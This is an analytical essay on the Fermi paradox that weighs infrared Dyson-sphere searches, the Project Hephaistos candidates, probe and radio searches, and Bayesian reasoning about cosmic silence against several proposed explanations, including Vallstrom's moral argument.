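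The second conclusion is weaker than it looks because N, about 18,600, counts only the galaxies whose limits fall below the 21 per cent threshold. A galaxy that gave off that much waste heat would have a higher limit, so the method would exclude it from N instead of detecting it. About 1,000 galaxies in the sample do have higher limits, and the method cannot show whether their infrared comes from dust or machines.

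In the fifth part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Olivia Curtis and colleagues examined only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each. Dyson spheres would dim a galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light while adding infrared, so a good model has to account for both changes. They tested their method by adding artificial waste heat to the data, and could detect civilisations that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that had stopped forming stars, or about 20 per cent in star-forming spirals.

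Curtis and colleagues studied 129 galaxies and found none whose light could be explained only by Dyson spheres. They conclude that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain civilisations using a quarter of the starlight. In a typical galaxy that had stopped forming stars and had no dominant black hole, they estimate that civilisations could be using at most 0.3 per cent. Galaxies with active black holes remain difficult to assess. In M77, a bright example, hot dust around the centre looked like a swarm of collectors using 18 per cent of the starlight. Excluding the centre reduced the estimate to 10 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

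Even the 0.3 per cent limit allows for a great deal of industry. In a galaxy as bright as 30 billion Suns, 0.3 per cent of the light is the output of 90 million Suns. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method to look for us. That astronomer could be confident of having found us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light-years.

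A 2016 search by Brian Lacki covered about three million galaxies and found nothing, but it could detect only galaxies completely enclosed behind artificial screens barely warmer than the cosmic background radiation. Together, these searches make galaxy-wide use of starlight look rare. They provide almost no evidence about civilisations that have settled a few thousand stars, or a whole galaxy with low-power probes.

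### Candidate Dyson spheres

A search for structures around single stars can detect much smaller civilisations. Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 and, as Vidal and colleagues note, soon explained that he meant a swarm of separate collectors, because a solid shell would be unstable. A partial swarm would let some starlight through and add infrared light.

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looked for this combination among about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues announced seven candidates, labelled A to G. All are M dwarfs, the small, dim red stars that are the most common type in the galaxy. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found in *Project Hephaistos* that the stars themselves looked normal. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but the spectra showed none of the usual signs of youth.

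The more likely explanation is that a distant, dusty galaxy happens to lie almost directly behind a star, so the galaxy's infrared light seems to come from the star. WISE blurs together objects closer than about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, and closer than about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

| Candidate | Temperature of the supposed structure | Share of starlight collected | Result of later checks |
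|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Another object 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Background galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Background galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | 176 K | 17% | No sign of contamination yet |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Background galaxy about 5 arcseconds away |

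*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) gave the first warning when it reported radio sources near A, B and G, since M dwarfs seldom emit steady, detectable radio waves. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) then showed that the source near G is a galaxy with an active black hole. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, got the results for A, B and C by comparing each star's exact position with the centre of the infrared light and checking deeper images.

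In another *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to separate stars D and E from the galaxies billions of light-years behind them. At 15 micrometres, star D supplied only about 2 per cent of the light attributed to it in WISE data. Neither star showed any sign of unexplained infrared of its own.

Candidate F could still be something unusual, but the lack of obvious contamination is weak evidence for that. Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination of D or E either, and images from the Webb telescope later showed a galaxy beside each.

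Suazo's team had expected few such coincidences. They estimated that a given star had a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a bright enough galaxy, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at both of its longest wavelengths. But as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. The calculation should then start from all five million stars, which gives about 60 cases, though other checks would have rejected many of them.

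A rare kind of dusty galaxy with a bright, hidden black hole could explain all seven candidates if the sky contains at least one per two square degrees. Surveys have found only about one per 30 square degrees, but they counted galaxies brighter than most of those needed to explain the candidates, and fainter ones should be much more common.

*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (September 2026) reports a new case of unexplained infrared light, which appears in every available exposure. A known neighbour 6.1 arcseconds away cannot account for it, but a hidden galaxy closer to the star might, and that is the natural first guess given what happened to D and E.

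If F also turns out to be a coincidence, the search will have found no Dyson spheres, which will count against some theories of compact minds. The five million stars it covered are about one in 20,000 of those in the galaxy. If 100,000 civilisations had each built one detectable sphere, the sample should have contained about five, and the chance of finding none would be 0.7 per cent. With 1,000 spheres, the chance would be 95 per cent. Finding none would therefore be moderately strong evidence against a galaxy full of Ćirković's city-states running on all the power of their stars, but the search would probably have missed a small number of them. It would also have missed very cold spheres, and complete ones that hid their stars from the satellite that measured the distances.

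### Artefacts and radio signals

Nobody has searched the solar system systematically for alien probes, so there is no result comparable to the infrared limits. Orbiting cameras have photographed nearly all of the Moon, but most of their images would not show an object much smaller than a metre, such as one of Ivliev's probes.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) proposes looking for signs of manufacturing. Ellery argues that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from natural processes, and that the Moon would make a better base. A self-replicating probe might build nuclear reactors there from local materials. The reactors' waste would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium and barium, which could outlast the machines. Ellery also suggests that a probe might bury a gift on the Moon in exchange for the materials it took, so that only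 a technologically capable species would find it.

The isotope proposal is useful because a laboratory could check it with lunar samples. But a normal result would rule out only reactors of that kind near where the sample was collected. A probe that ran on sunlight, or that never landed on the Moon, would leave no such trace. The idea of a buried gift is much harder to test, because finding nothing at one site would not rule out a gift buried elsewhere.

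Radio searches are more advanced but still cover few of the possible signals. A signal might arrive at any frequency, from any direction and at any time, and it might be too faint to detect. In the first part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Wright and colleagues called the lack of signals "very weak evidence" against communicating civilisations in the Milky Way. They cited a 2013 search whose results suggest at most about one radio-loud civilisation per million solar masses of stars, which would still allow tens of thousands in the galaxy.

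### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation from earlier sections predicts for the four kinds of evidence. Some proponents never made explicit predictions, so several entries are inferences from their arguments. The last row gives the state of the tests.

| Explanation | Galaxy-scale heat | Structures around single stars | Artefacts near the Sun | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
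| Civilisations are very rare | None | None | None | None |
| Vallstrom's restraint | None | Few, if any | Unlikely | Few |
| Ćirković's city-states | None | Yes, around home stars | Tiny probes possible | Very few |
| Corbet's mundane galaxy | None | None | Few or none | Weak leakage, no lasting beacons |
| Waiting for a colder universe | Little at present | Few | Guard machines | None |
| Zoo hypothesis | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Hidden watchers | None for now |
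| Dark forest | None | None | Weapons, if hunters came early | None |
| Ivliev's quiet expansion | None | None | Small probes, perhaps very sparse | Rare |
| Common loud expanders | Strong | Many | Yes | Possible |
| **Tested so far?** | **Yes for warm heat, only partly for cold** | **Partly, in one star in 20,000** | **Hardly at all** | **Only a small part** |

The best-tested prediction, that there is no strong galaxy-scale heat, does little to distinguish the explanations because nearly all of them make it. Not finding such heat is strong evidence against loud expanders being common, but it leaves most other explanations about as likely as before. Searches around single stars do more to distinguish the remaining explanations, because they should detect city-states on full power but not Corbet's civilisations.

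Corbet's explanation in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* is easier to test than most. He accepts that a single beacon or Dyson sphere would disprove it. He also thinks there is a reasonable chance of contact within a historically short time, so his explanation will become less plausible if much larger radio telescopes still detect nothing.

### Vallstrom's proposed signs

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom recommends searching for projects whose returns might not diminish, rather than for Type III civilisations. For example, a mind that wants to last as long as possible might keep gaining from anything that delays its end. He suggests three possible signs, which he calls speculative.

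**Engineered galaxy clusters.** Vallstrom suggests that a few large galaxy clusters might be more useful than many small ones once cosmic expansion has isolated each cluster. Gravity also gathers galaxies into larger clusters, so large clusters would be a sign of engineering only if there were more of them than cosmologists expect from gravity alone. Cosmologists can calculate the number to expect, but Vallstrom doesn't say how large the excess should be. He also allows that small clusters might be fine, in which case there would be no excess.

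**Altered star formation.** Vallstrom's suggestion that superintelligences interfere with star formation could be properly tested if someone specified which stars should be missing, from which galaxies, and how many. Astronomers would then have to rule out natural causes, such as differences in gas and dust. Vallstrom thinks this idea may be less unrealistic than the next one.

Measurements of nearby galaxies suggest that the universe is expanding about 9 per cent faster than measurements of the early universe imply. If we lived in a large region with unusually little matter, the denser surroundings would pull nearby galaxies outwards and make the local expansion look faster. Vallstrom raises the possibility that superintelligences emptied such a region. He acknowledges that recent studies tend to find that such a region alone is not enough to explain the discrepancy.

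The scale of such a project makes it a poor fit for his theory. Minds that avoid building a Type III civilisation because of its impact would be unlikely to attempt it. In a simple approximation, the region would need to have about half the average density. If matter spread out from a sphere a billion light-years in radius until its density halved, the edge would move outwards by about 260 million light-years. To cover that distance in five billion years, matter at the edge would have to travel at about 5 per cent of the speed of light, so its kinetic energy would exceed a thousandth of its mass-energy. Per kilogram, that is more energy than the Sun will release as light during the roughly ten billion years it burns hydrogen in its core.

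Precise versions of all three ideas could fail a test, but that would not undermine Vallstrom's main theory. He adds that perhaps every project has diminishing returns in the long run, so his theory is compatible with finding these signs or finding none. His prediction that there are no Type III civilisations is easier to challenge, because one confirmed case would count against it, although the words "on the whole" would allow some exceptions.

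### How silence changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change one's confidence in competing explanations. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the observation if that explanation is true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose someone starts with the priors below. "Silence" here means that no expander has settled the Milky Way and no other galaxy gives off heat on a galactic scale.

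| Explanation | Prior | Probability of silence if true | Product | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are very rare | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| All civilisations show restraint | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Loud expanders are common | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silence eliminates loud expanders and so makes restraint more probable. But restraint and rarity predict silence equally well, so silence gives no reason to prefer either. Rarity was five times as probable as restraint at the start and remains so. Someone who started with restraint at 0.5 and rarity at 0.1 would still favour restraint by five to one. Vallstrom's theory is therefore consistent with the silence, but he needs other evidence to show that it is better than rarity.

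The calculation also favours restraint by assuming that no civilisation ever makes an exception. Each possible exception makes silence slightly better evidence for rarity. Suppose there are 100,000 civilisations and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of expanding loudly. The chance that none does is about 37 per cent. Replacing 1 with 0.37 in the second row gives restraint a final probability of 0.07 and rarity 0.93, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1 in favour of rarity.

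Finding an old, quiet civilisation could shift the odds in favour of restraint. Suppose a future search has a 1 in 100 chance of finding one if the restraint explanation is true, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if civilisations are rare. A discovery would multiply the odds in favour of restraint by ten, from 5 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour. A search that found nothing would hardly change the odds, because that result is very likely under either explanation.

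### Why an empty galaxy may be unsurprising

The priors in that example were arbitrary, but *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, suggests that rarity deserves a high prior. People who use the Drake equation usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor. The result can suggest that the galaxy contains many civilisations even when nobody knows the factors well enough to say so.

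"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which nine factors together determine whether a civilisation arises at a given star, and the best guess for each is 1 in 10. Multiplying them gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If every guess were exactly right, the chance of an empty galaxy would be e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

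If each factor could instead equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average for each is still 0.1, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But the factors multiply, so a few low values are enough to make civilisations very rare, while the cases with high values pull up the average number of civilisations. In half the cases the galaxy would be expected to contain fewer than nine civilisations, and the overall chance that it contains none is about 21 per cent.

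Real uncertainty is much wider than this, especially about how often life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges based on current scientific knowledge and took account of the silence. They put the probability that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe.

Their argument bears on Vallstrom's premise that old societies are probably abundant. He writes that our ignorance of how life began perhaps shouldn't lead us to think its chances are minuscule. That is a fair point about a best guess, but even if the best guess is fairly high, there can be a substantial probability that the galaxy is empty, as long as much lower values remain plausible. He also cites a survey in which 87 per cent of 521 astrobiologists agreed that extraterrestrial life is likely. The question covered any kind of life, so the result gives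 little support to an abundance of technological societies.

The percentages depend heavily on how much weight one gives to extremely low rates for the origin of life. If astronomers found life that had begun independently on a nearby planet, those rates would become much less plausible, and so would an empty galaxy, though intelligence or technology might still be rare. For now, the argument shows that silence can be explained without a special mechanism, but it doesn't show that civilisations are rare.

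### Where observers can arise

The zero in the Bayesian table also needs qualifying. If expanders take over living planets or prevent new civilisations from arising, every civilisation that wonders about the silence will find its own galaxy unsettled, no matter how many other galaxies have been settled.

This weakens the evidence from the Milky Way. Suppose we observe only that no expander has reached Earth. If loud expanders have left some galaxies empty, observers in those galaxies would see the same thing. On one way of reasoning, the observation then has a probability of 1 under all three explanations, so the priors do not change. Another way gives more weight to explanations under which more observers exist. Kipping considers this rule in his model of expansion between galaxies.

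Other galaxies provide a better test than our own, because we could exist whether or not expanders had filled them. Wright and colleagues made this point in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* before the WISE results were available. If each galaxy had an independent 50% chance of being filled by loud expanders, the chance that none of the 129 galaxies in the 2026 search was filled would be less than one in 10³⁸.

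Galaxies are not independent samples if expanders travel between them. All our neighbours could lie in a region that expanders have not reached, so nearby galaxies might be empty even if most of the universe were full. If expanders also move at nearly the speed of light, as Hanson's grabby aliens might, they would arrive soon after the first sign of them, so few observers would see them coming. The infrared searches are therefore strong evidence against loud expanders that stay in their own galaxies or travel slowly, but weaker evidence against very fast ones that started far away.

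The same effect does not favour restraint, because quiet civilisations leave planets alone and observers could arise among them just as they could in an empty galaxy. Our own existence therefore does little to show whether civilisations are restrained or rare.

### Moral lessons from silence

Vallstrom also uses the silence to draw conclusions about how humans should behave. His premises are that old societies or super-AIs probably exist or have existed, and that there is some reason to think they have evolved morally. Since they don't seem to build Type III civilisations or colonise everything they can reach, he writes, "we should probably not aim to do that either". Relying on the same premises, he infers that they reject utilitarianism, since they have not relieved suffering here.

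The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which silence does not support. In the Bayesian example, there is an 83 per cent chance that civilisations are very rare. If they are, we may learn nothing about ethics from an empty galaxy. There is only a 17 per cent chance that there are other civilisations to learn from.

Even in that case, restraint could have many causes besides moral wisdom. Old minds might stay at home because they fear one another, because a government forbids them to leave, or because their machines cannot survive the journey. If there were an even chance that they held back for moral reasons, the overall probability that moral restraint explains the silence would be about 8 per cent.

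Another weakness of the inference about utilitarianism is that a utilitarian civilisation might not have reached us, or might not know that we exist. If it set out from 5,000 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, it would need 50,000 years to get here. It might also have chosen to create happy beings elsewhere rather than interfere with an unfamiliar biosphere. Vallstrom's other objections to utilitarianism, which are based on philosophy and evolutionary psychology, do not depend on the silence.

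It is also unclear why humans should copy minds in such different circumstances. On Vallstrom's own account, nothing is good or bad in advance, and morality consists of adaptations to problems of cooperation. A superintelligence that has all the energy it can use might give up little by leaving the next star alone. Humans still gain a great deal from more energy, and moving into space could protect them from disasters on Earth. A rule that solved the superintelligence's problem might therefore not solve the humans' problem.
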